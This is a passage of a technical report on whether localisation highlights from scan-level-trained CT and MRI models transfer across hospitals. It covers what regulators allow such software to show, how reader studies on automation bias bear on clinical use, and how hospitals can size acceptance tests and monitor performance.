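| Mean pooling of vectors | 0.867 | 0.100 | 0.069 |
| Attention pooling | 0.871 | 0.106 | 0.087 |

Attention pooling ranked patients very slightly better but tended to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The first two methods were trained on single images, each given its patient's label, so the methods differed in training as well as pooling. Ultrasound examinations in this study averaged six images, far fewer than the slices in a CT scan, so the errors may be a different size on CT. Taking the highest image score did badly in both settings, probably because each extra image can raise it.

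Geysels and colleagues measured the raw probabilities and did not correct them. The standard correction fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, on labelled scans from the new hospital:

log-odds of disease = *a* + *b* · (log-odds of the model's score),

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A perfectly calibrated model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. If *b* is 0.5 and *a* is 0, the model is overconfident, and a score of 0.95 should read 0.81.

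When only the rate of disease differs, *b* stays at 1 and *a* is the log-odds of the new rate minus the log-odds of the old one, so no fitting is needed. If the rate falls from 41 to 5 per cent, *a* is −2.58, and the example scan's score of 0.93 becomes a probability of 0.50.

Recalibration with a positive *b* keeps the scans in the same order, so it cannot improve the AUROC. It corrects probabilities and thresholds, but it cannot fix a network that relies on the wrong features. It also needs enough local scans to estimate *b* well. If 5 per cent of scans show a haemorrhage, 200 consecutive scans contain only about ten, which is too few. The false alarm rate is much easier to check, because about 190 of those scans have no haemorrhage.

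### Ignoring damaged slices

Some scanners produce faults that affect only a few slices. *Uncertainty-aware multiple-instance learning for reliable classification* (de Vente, van Ginneken and colleagues, 2024) presents UBIX, which estimates how uncertain the network is about each slice and reduces or removes the contribution of the most uncertain slices before pooling. It works on an already trained model and needs no scans from the new hospital.

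De Vente and colleagues graded age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, from optical coherence tomography, which images the retina with light, so their test provides no evidence for CT or MRI. They trained on one manufacturer's scans and tested on other manufacturers' scans, which included black slices caused by blinking, flipped slices, shadows and noise. They measured agreement with the correct grade using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more. On the other manufacturers' scans, kappa fell from 0.861 to 0.708 with UBIX, and from 0.852 to 0.084, barely better than chance, for a 3D network without it.

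The gap between the two models doesn't measure the effect of UBIX alone, because one model pools separate slices and the other processes the volume as a whole. De Vente and colleagues suggest that UBIX could also be used on CT scans with metal artefacts. For example, if metal streaks in a healthy head CT give slice 30 a score of 0.95 and every other slice scores 0.05, max pooling raises a false alarm, and dropping slice 30 prevents it.

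A slice can also look unfamiliar because it shows a rare kind of haemorrhage. Dropping that slice would remove the evidence for the disease, so a test on CT would have to count missed haemorrhages as well as avoided false alarms. The method does not help with differences that affect the whole scan, such as the contrast phase.

### Training for the weakest hospital

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a hospital with few scans has little influence. Group-robust training gives more weight to whichever hospital the network currently does worst on. Johnny and colleagues start with equal weights and, after each small batch of scans, multiply the weight of hospital *g* by exp(0.01 · ℓ_g), where ℓ_g is the average loss on its scans. They then rescale the weights to sum to 1. If one hospital's loss stays at 0.7 and another's at 0.2, the first has about twice the weight of the second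 after one pass through the study's 1,222 training scans.

They add a penalty to the loss to prevent one hospital from receiving all the weight. The penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and equal weights. On their four-centre COVID-19 task, the F1 score averaged over classes and hospitals was 0.835 with α = 0.5, compared with 0.804 for ordinary weighted training and 0.827 for focal loss, which emphasises difficult scans.

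There are several reasons to doubt that the gain is real:

- The 308 validation scans come from the same four centres as the training scans, so the experiment does not test an unseen hospital.
- Johnny and colleagues used those 308 scans to decide when to stop training and to compare settings of α, which tends to inflate the best result.
- One centre has no COVID-19 scans in the validation set. Its F1 for COVID-19 apparently counts as 0, which would cap the overall score at 0.875.
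- As the paper prints its equations, α cannot affect training. The penalty depends only on the hospital weights, and the rule that updates those weights does not contain it. Unless the code differs, the spread from 0.817 to 0.835 between settings of α is chance variation, and it is larger than the lead over focal loss.

The idea is reasonable for a developer who has scans from several hospitals and wants the model to work well at all of them. Showing that it helps at a new hospital would require the leave-one-out design that Geysels and colleagues used.

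### Whether the highlighted locations transfer

Few studies measure how well a model locates disease on scans from another hospital. The most direct is *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Deep Learning-Based Detectors for Intracranial Hemorrhage Subtype Localization* (2026), though its models were trained with region labels rather than scan-level labels. Lee, Muzakky and colleagues trained six detectors on slices with a box around each haemorrhage, from either BHX (six centres in New Delhi) or RSNA+ (a version of the RSNA head CTs with boxes), then tested each one, unchanged, on the other dataset. The table gives the overlap (Dice) between predicted and reference boxes for the newest detector, trained on BHX.

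| Haemorrhage | BHX, held-out slices | RSNA+ |
|---|---|---|
| In the brain tissue | 0.875 | 0.337 |
| Subdural (under the brain's outer membrane) | 0.891 | 0.323 |
| In the brain's fluid spaces | 0.834 | 0.144 |
| Epidural (between membrane and skull) | 0.875 | 0.083 |
| Subarachnoid | 0.839 | 0.050 |

Training on RSNA+ and testing on BHX also lowered the overlap, by 0.17 to 0.74. The newest detector led on several kinds of haemorrhage when the test scans came from the same source as the training scans, but no detector stayed ahead on all of them when tested on scans from elsewhere.

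Part of the loss probably comes from how the boxes were drawn. Lee and colleagues found that the two collections differ in the size, shape and number of boxes per slice. If one team draws one 40 cm² box around a long, thin bleed and the other draws two 15 cm² boxes inside it, the Dice score between the large box and either small one is 0.55. Their shared area is 38 per cent of their combined area, so a rule that requires 50 per cent would count the bleed as missed, although both teams marked the same blood.

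The scores on BHX may also be too high. Lee and colleagues describe the split in numbers of images (10,267 and 1,141), and if neighbouring slices from one patient were in both sets, the detectors were trained on images very similar to the test images. But annotation style alone is unlikely to explain everything. The detector's false alarms included bright grooves and areas next to the skull, and it missed small or faint bleeds.

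The implications for a model trained only with scan-level labels are unclear. Such a model never learns anyone's way of drawing boxes, so its score cannot drop because it learned a different way from the one used in the test set. But it also has less information to separate blood from whatever accompanies it. Teneggi and colleagues tested this kind of model on two outside datasets, CQ500 and CT-ICH, and its highlights were about as good as those of the slice-trained network. That comparison does not measure how much either network's performance dropped between RSNA and the outside datasets.

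STAT's 62 per cent hit rate for nodules on LIDC is somewhat encouraging because those scans come from outside CT-RATE, but the encoder had probably seen some of the images in pretraining. The test was also easier than the one on CT-RATE scans, because the best patch counted as a hit if it landed on any nodule in the scan.

On MRI, *Annotation-free deep learning for detection and segmentation of fetal germinal matrix-intraventricular hemorrhage* (2026) reports a Dice score of 0.525 on outside scans for FreeHemoSeg, which outlines bleeding in fetal brains. For the smallest bleeds, Dice was 0.520 on internal scans and 0.463 on outside scans, and for the larger grades the two ranges overlapped. Localisation therefore does not always fail on outside scans, though this method learned without annotations and not from scan-level labels. *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging*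 (2026) comes closer to testing scan-level training. It trains on RSNA's labels alone and compares the resulting outlines with masks from a separate collection, BHSD. However, RSNA's labels are for single slices, so a developer would have to repeat the test with one label per scan.

A change in scan range can make a model highlight the wrong slices even when image quality stays the same. If a second hospital starts its head CTs 5 cm lower, the stack gains ten slices at the start, and the bleed in the example scan moves from slices 14–25 of 34 to slices 24–35 of 44. The centre-focused baseline, which had put all its weight on slices with blood, now puts 6 per cent there. A network that has learned to favour the middle of the stack would fail in the same way, though its scan-level score might hardly change.

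The outside test should include a small set of scans with slice-level marks, made by the same radiologists under the same written rules as the home hospital's set. The developer can then score the model and the centre-focused baseline on both sets. If both scores drop on the outside set, the model was probably relying on position. If only the model's score drops, the new scanner or the new patients are more likely causes.

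## Deciding what the highlighted locations may be used for in the clinic

A wrong location does more harm in some clinical uses of a model than in others. The table lists five uses, from least to most demanding.

| Use | Evidence it needs | Harm if the location is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a scan for earlier reading | Sensitivity and false alarm rate at the hospital's threshold and disease rate; shorter waits for urgent scans | None, if the software shows no location |
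| Open the scan at a slice | How often the slice shows disease, compared with the centre-focused baseline | The reader sees a clean slice and dismisses a real bleed, or finds one bleed and overlooks another |
| Mark a region | How often the mark is on disease, false marks per scan, and a study with readers | Needless follow-up of a harmless spot, or a missed lesion outside the mark |
| Explain the result | Tests that the highlighted slices drove the score, and a study showing that readers reject more wrong results | Staff trust a model that relies on a shortcut |
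| Rule out disease without a reader | Very high sensitivity, measured on hundreds of positive scans | A highlight cannot help, because nobody looks at the scan |

### Flagging a scan for earlier reading

Flagging scans to be read first requires only a good score for the whole scan. Suppose 20 head CTs are waiting, a radiologist needs six minutes for each, and the software flags three. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, the average wait is 57 minutes. If the radiologist reads the flagged scans first, those wait 6 minutes on average and the other 17 wait 66. A scan with a bleed that the software missed therefore waits nine minutes longer on average, but the radiologist still reads it.

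Triage can still work when most alarms are false. The US Food and Drug Administration's clearance summary for BriefCase-Triage (February 2025) describes Aidoc software that flags lung clots on contrast-enhanced CTs taken for other reasons. In a test on 498 scans from six US sites, its sensitivity was 91.7 per cent and its specificity 91.4 per cent. The share of correct alarms in the summary is 22.2 per cent, which corresponds to a clot in about 2.6 per cent of scans, although about half of the test scans showed one. At the lower rate, nearly four in five alarms are false, and each delays the other patients in the queue by a few minutes.

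### What US rules allow software to show

Triage software has its own US rule, 21 CFR 892.2080, reproduced by CustomsMobile, which last checked the text in July 2026. The software may notify clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting. It may not use marks, highlights or other cues to show where in the original image a suspected finding lies, and it may not remove scans from the reading queue. Normal reading remains the default for every scan. The developer has to show that the triage works, for example that clinicians review urgent scans sooner.

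The FDA definition of this product category is just as narrow: it allows no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. Products in the category differ slightly in the previews they show. BriefCase-Triage shows a pop-up and a compressed greyscale preview with the caption "not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only", and the preview does not mark the clot. Innolitics, a site that copies FDA records, describes the same kind of unannotated, low-quality preview for Aidoc's head CT haemorrhage software, which the FDA cleared in 2022. The FDA summary of Scaida BrainCT-ICH (2025) describes haemorrhage software that shows no preview. Annalise Enterprise flags recent infarcts on head CT, and its FDA summary (2026) describes a viewer for previewing the images, but the software may not direct attention to parts of them.

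| Product | Finding | What the user sees | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BriefCase-Triage | Lung clot | Notification, unmarked preview | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Scaida BrainCT-ICH | Haemorrhage | Notification only | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| Annalise Enterprise, slices up to 1.5 mm | Recent infarct | Notification, preview viewer | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| Annalise Enterprise, slices of 1.5 to 5 mm | Recent infarct | The same | 85.7% | 83.2% |

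Annalise Enterprise is probably the closest of these to a model trained with scan-level labels, because radiologists labelled which findings were present in its more than 200,000 training scans. It has separate thresholds for thin and thick slices.

A preview slice can influence a clinician even without a highlight. If the developer uses attention weights to choose the slice and it happens to show no abnormality, a doctor glancing at it on a phone might dismiss a correct alarm. The developer should therefore test how the slice is chosen the same way it tests highlights.

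Software that marks locations falls under other rules. Rule 892.2070 covers software that directs clinicians' attention to parts of an image but may not perform triage or recommend a diagnosis. Rule 892.2090 covers software that detects, locates and characterises findings. Both require the developer to show that readers perform better with the software than without it. Rule 892.2090 also requires a separate test of location accuracy, and the test readers must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience. A developer who adds an attention highlight to a cleared triage product is therefore proposing a different product that requires much more evidence.

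A coloured overlay can also reach the market as a measuring tool. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, which outlines unusually bright areas on each slice of a head CT and calculates their volume, under the rule for image processing systems (892.2050). The company compared the outlines with those of trained radiologists, and the test required an upper confidence limit below 7.5 mL for the average volume error and a lower confidence limit above 0.70 for Dice. STAT, the report-trained model for chest CT, had a Dice score of 0.137. Fresh blood is much easier to outline than most chest findings, but a map learned from scan-level labels would probably still need masks to pass such a test.

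A petition in October 2025 asked the FDA to exempt some imaging software from premarket review. It covered triage software and the image analysers of rule 892.2070, among other types, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. In its comments on the petition, RSNA noted that most imaging models are trained only on retrospective data and that prospective trials are still relatively scarce.

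Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, reports another clearance, from November 2026, for software that covers findings as different as bowel perforation and a fractured tailbone. A hospital that installs such software needs a separate false alarm rate for each finding, because nine small rates can add up to a large one. If each finding raised a false alarm in 3 per cent of scans, independently of the others, 24 per cent of healthy scans would trigger at least one.

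### The position in the European Union

The EU classifies software by the decisions that depend on it. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for diagnosis is at least class IIa, and is class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. All three classes need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks medical devices. The regulation has no separate triage category that forbids marking locations, so an EU product may both raise an alarm and highlight a location if the manufacturer's evidence supports both.

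The AI Act of 2024 classes AI products that need such a certificate as high-risk, which adds duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act originally set August 2027 as their start date for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to a year. Developers should check which date applies before planning a launch.

### How readers respond to right and wrong marks

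US regulators ask for reader studies because an accurate mark does not guarantee a better diagnosis. In the reader study most relevant to this report, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial software and once without. The researchers chose the scans so that ten had at least one false mark and the other ten had only correct ones. When reading with marks, the radiologists looked at the marks first and then at the original images.

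The second column of the table shows how often readers were certain there was no aneurysm at a place the software had falsely marked. The three readers in each group all rated the same ten such places.

| Readers | Certain there was no aneurysm | Sensitivity per aneurysm | Specificity per patient | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, without marks | 19 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 228 s |
| Residents, with marks | 7 of 30 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 164 s |
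| Radiologists, without marks | 18 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 157 s |
| Radiologists, with marks | 14 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 126 s |
| Neuroradiologists, without marks | 19 of 30 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 154 s |
| Neuroradiologists, with marks | 19 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 118 s |

Marks helped the residents find every aneurysm, but also led them to recommend a follow-up MRI 21 times at falsely marked places, compared with 9 times without marks. False marks did not change how the neuroradiologists rated those places. Marks saved time in all three groups. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

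With three readers per group, the differences between groups are uncertain, and the drop in the residents' specificity could be chance (p = 0.20). Kim and colleagues also showed readers five correct examples beforehand to build trust, which may have strengthened the effect. More importantly for models trained with scan-level labels, they selected scans for false and correct marks, not for missed aneurysms. Their study therefore provides little evidence about highlights that fall on clean slices while the real lesion lies elsewhere, the typical failure of attention weights.

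Other reader experiments mostly use chest radiographs or mammograms. Readers can see such an image all at once, so the effects may differ for a scan made up of many slices.

When AI advice is correct, highlighting the regions that support it can improve accuracy more than showing a typical example of the suggested disease. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians each diagnosed eight chest radiographs with simulated AI advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Some physicians saw boxes around the supporting regions, and others saw examples. When the advice was correct, 92.8 per cent of diagnoses were right with boxes and 85.3 per cent with examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians with boxes also decided faster and accepted advice with less checking, whether or not it was correct. The experiment did not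 compare boxes or examples with advice alone.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions on chest radiographs when the software also showed a highlight. The paper argues that a highlight can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning, because it can point clinicians to evidence they can judge for themselves.

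Highlights may do little to help clinicians recognise a faulty model. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest radiographs. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73.0 per cent of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with highlights. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with highlights, and the difference between those two drops was within the margin of error. Few clinicians seem to have used the highlights to spot the bias, although the highlights should have revealed it.

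Wrong advice is harmful even without a highlight. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which probably built trust in the rest. Given the drop among very experienced readers, a hospital cannot rely on seniority alone to protect against wrong suggestions, even though the neuroradiologists in the MRI study resisted false marks.

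More recent studies find smaller effects, or do not separate the effect of the heat map from that of the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people interpreting radiographs received a heat map and a yes-or-no answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the changes were +13.0 and −9.6 points. With those changes, the feedback would raise students' average accuracy if it was right more than about 42 per cent of the time, but the patients it helped would not be the ones it harmed. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared methods of explaining AI diagnoses of radiographs to physicians. Across all methods, physicians accepted half of the false diagnoses, and heat maps led to the most wrong answers. Each physician saw only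 one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per method, so the ranking of the methods is tentative.

### Taking a reader to a slice or a region

A highlight's usefulness depends largely on how easily the radiologist can check it. If the software opens the example scan at slice 20, the radiologist sees blood at once. If it opens the scan at slice 6, the radiologist sees normal brain and has to read all 34 slices to tell whether the highlight is a false alarm or the bleed is elsewhere. A correct highlight therefore saves time, but a wrong one does not and may lead the radiologist to stop searching too early.

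A slice highlight is reasonable for head CT if it clearly beats the centre-focused baseline and the radiologist still reads the whole scan. The Tufts results suggest that plain attention pooling does not clearly beat that baseline and that Normal Guidance might. The software can also show several slices from different parts of the stack, which lowers the risk that a reader stops at the first bleed.

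A hospital can reduce over-reliance by showing the highlights only as a second check, after the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. This loses most of the time saved in the MRI study, where readers saw the highlights first, so it suits residents better than experienced staff with a long queue of scans. No study described here compares showing highlights before and after the first opinion.

Marking a region requires more accuracy, because a mark looks like a finding. Kim and colleagues' readers treated a false mark as a possible aneurysm that needed follow-up. On chest CT, STAT's best patch missed the finding in nearly two out of three cases, and marks with that error rate would probably do more harm through unnecessary follow-up than good. With such a model, naming the lung or lobe may be safer than drawing an outline, since the best patch was on the correct side 81 per cent of the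 time. However, a radiologist can usually see the side without help.

### Explaining a result

A caption such as "suspected haemorrhage, see slice 20" tells the radiologist which slice to check. "Haemorrhage detected because of slice 20" also claims that the slice led to the model's finding, and the evidence for such claims is weak. There are no deletion tests of the slice weights in CT models, and on breast MRI the attention weights did better than a random order but worse than Grad-CAM.

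Even a faithful highlight has limited value as a safeguard if clinicians don't use it to reject wrong answers, and Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that they don't. Faithfulness tests are more useful to developers and hospital physicists, who can examine hundreds of highlights together and look for a shortcut such as a swollen scalp. The neutral caption is the better choice for staff at the workstation until a reader study shows that explanations help them catch errors.

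### Ruling out disease without a reader

The most demanding use is to let the software clear scans that no radiologist will read. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that Vara received EU certification in September 2026 to do this for normal breast screening examinations in 32 European countries. Disease is more common on emergency CTs than on screening mammograms, and a missed bleed can kill within hours.

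US triage products may not be used to rule out disease. Under the triage rule, every scan stays in the queue, and the FDA summary of Annalise Enterprise states that the absence of a notification does not exclude an infarct. Scaida BrainCT-ICH misses about 13 in 100 haemorrhages, which supports this caution. That miss rate is acceptable only because a radiologist reads those scans later.

The share of negative results that are correct can be high despite such misses. For BriefCase-Triage it is 99.8 per cent, although the software misses about 8 per cent of clots. At a disease rate of 2.6 per cent, a program that never raised an alarm would still be right 97.4 per cent of the time.

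To show with 95 per cent confidence that software misses fewer than 1 per cent of bleeds, a hospital needs 299 positive scans with no misses, or 473 with one. If 5 per cent of scans show a bleed, collecting 299 positive scans takes about 6,000 consecutive patients. Highlighted locations do not make this easier, because a negative scan has no diseased slice to show and its attention weights may be close to arbitrary. No evidence in this report comes near this level of proof for CT and MRI models trained only with scan-level labels.

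### Working out the size of an acceptance test

Before staff use the highlights, the hospital should test them on its own scans. Suppose the software opens each flagged head CT at one slice, and the hospital counts a success if that slice shows blood according to a radiologist who has not seen the software's output. If the expected success rate is *p* and the hospital wants a margin of error of *d*, the number of scans it needs is

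*n* = 1.96² · *p* · (1 − *p*) / *d²*.

With *p* = 0.90 and *d* = 0.05, this gives 138.3, so the hospital needs 139 positive scans with slice-level labels. If the software succeeds on 125 of them, its success rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 84 to 94 per cent. The Scaida test had about 188 scans with haemorrhage, and its confidence interval for sensitivity was about as wide, at 81.1 to 90.8 per cent.

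The software shows a slice only when it flags a scan, so the 139 scans must all be flagged ones. At a sensitivity of 90 per cent, the hospital needs about 155 scans with a bleed to get 139 that are flagged. If 125 of the 139 highlights are correct, the software finds and correctly locates the bleed in 125 of 155 patients, or 81 per cent. Reporting only that 90 per cent of the highlights were correct would hide the bleeds the software missed.

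At a disease rate of 5 per cent, collecting 155 positive scans takes about 3,100 consecutive head CTs, or more than three months at 30 a day. Searching old reports for "haemorrhage" is faster, but it leaves out bleeds that the original radiologist overlooked, which are the cases where software could help most. A practical compromise is to collect positive scans from the archive and add a smaller consecutive sample, which also gives the local false alarm rate.

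Estimating a success rate to within 5 points takes fewer scans than proving that the rate is high enough. If the hospital requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 85 per cent, the software must succeed on at least 127 of the 139 scans. Software with a true success rate of 90 per cent would pass that test only about 36 per cent of the time. The test would need about 360 scans to give that software an 80 per cent chance of passing. The hospital has to choose its requirement before the test, because 125 successes out of 139 would be enough to estimate the rate to within 5 points but not to show that it is above 85 per cent.

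The hospital should grade the centre-focused baseline on the same scans as the model. If the baseline succeeded on 70 per cent of them, roughly its rate on the RSNA head CTs, a model that succeeded on 90 per cent would be 20 percentage points better. On a set of large, central bleeds, the baseline itself might reach 90 per cent, and the same result from the model would then be no improvement.

### Which subgroups need their own count

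Even when the overall rate is acceptable, the highlights may fail on most scans in one group. A margin of 10 points takes only 35 scans, so the 139 scans could give rough estimates for four groups of similar size. Rare groups need extra scans, which the hospital should leave out of the overall rate.

The first step is to count localisation failures separately for each type of disease. In the Scaida test, 7.4 per cent of the haemorrhages were epidural, so a random sample of 139 would include only about ten. Even if the software located all ten, its true failure rate for that type could still be as high as 26 per cent. Small bleeds and bleeds near the top or bottom of the head also need separate counts, because averages are weighted towards large central ones.

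Scans with several lesions need a stricter definition of success, such as a highlight on every lesion. At the rates that Harvey and colleagues found, about ten of 139 positive head CTs would have several lesions, compared with 49 of 139 positive chest CTs.

Each scanner and slice thickness in regular use also needs a count, as do patient groups that differ in anatomy or in how they reach the hospital, such as people who have had brain surgery. US rules call for the same kind of breakdown from developers, with enough cases from each important group to estimate performance. A hospital can save work by testing only the groups that the developer's summary doesn't cover.

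False alarms need a separate sample, because staff will learn to ignore software that repeatedly marks calcifications or bone edges.

### Monitoring after installation

A hospital can record the software's output for the first weeks without showing it to anyone. Because the software cannot yet influence the radiologists' reports, these weeks give a baseline for later months.

The alarm rate is the easiest number to follow. Suppose a hospital does 900 head CTs a month, 5 per cent of them show haemorrhage, and the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent. The software should raise about 126 alarms a month, and chance will rarely change that number by more than 30. The new scanner in the earlier example, which raised every score by 0.5, would increase it to about 230. The hospital should count alarms separately for each scanner, because a fault on one of five machines may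 barely change the total. It should also track the number and thickness of slices.

Counting alarms doesn't show whether the highlights are still right. In the same hospital, the software correctly flags about 40 bleeds a month, and for each one the radiologist can record with one click whether the highlighted slice showed blood. If the highlights are right 90 per cent of the time, about four answers a month will be no. If the hospital investigates whenever at least nine answers in a month are no, it will investigate unnecessarily about once every five years. If the success rate falls to 75 per cent, it will investigate in about 70 per cent of months.

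These clicks come from radiologists who have already seen the highlight, and the reader studies show that it can strongly influence them. A second radiologist should therefore mark some of the scans each month without seeing the software's output. Missed bleeds need a different check, because radiologists who expect an alarm for every bleed may read unflagged scans less carefully and miss the same bleeds as the software. Reviewing the first scan of patients whose bleed appeared only on a repeat scan a few days later can uncover some of these misses.

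Changes in the radiologists' behaviour are also worth tracking. If their reading times keep falling and they no longer overrule any alarms, they may have stopped checking the software's output. The hospital can also count second bleeds that radiologists missed after the software highlighted the first.

After a software update, these test results may no longer apply. The FDA now approves plans that let a company make specified changes without a new review, and Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity has such a plan. For measuring software with one, a US rule of June 2026 (892.2055) requires the labelling to include a version history and describe how users will learn of changes. The hospital should keep its labelled acceptance scans and run them through every new version before using it.

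The hospital should also decide in advance when to switch the highlights off. If their success rate falls below the agreed limit but sensitivity and the alarm rate are stable, the software can continue to flag scans for earlier reading without showing a location.
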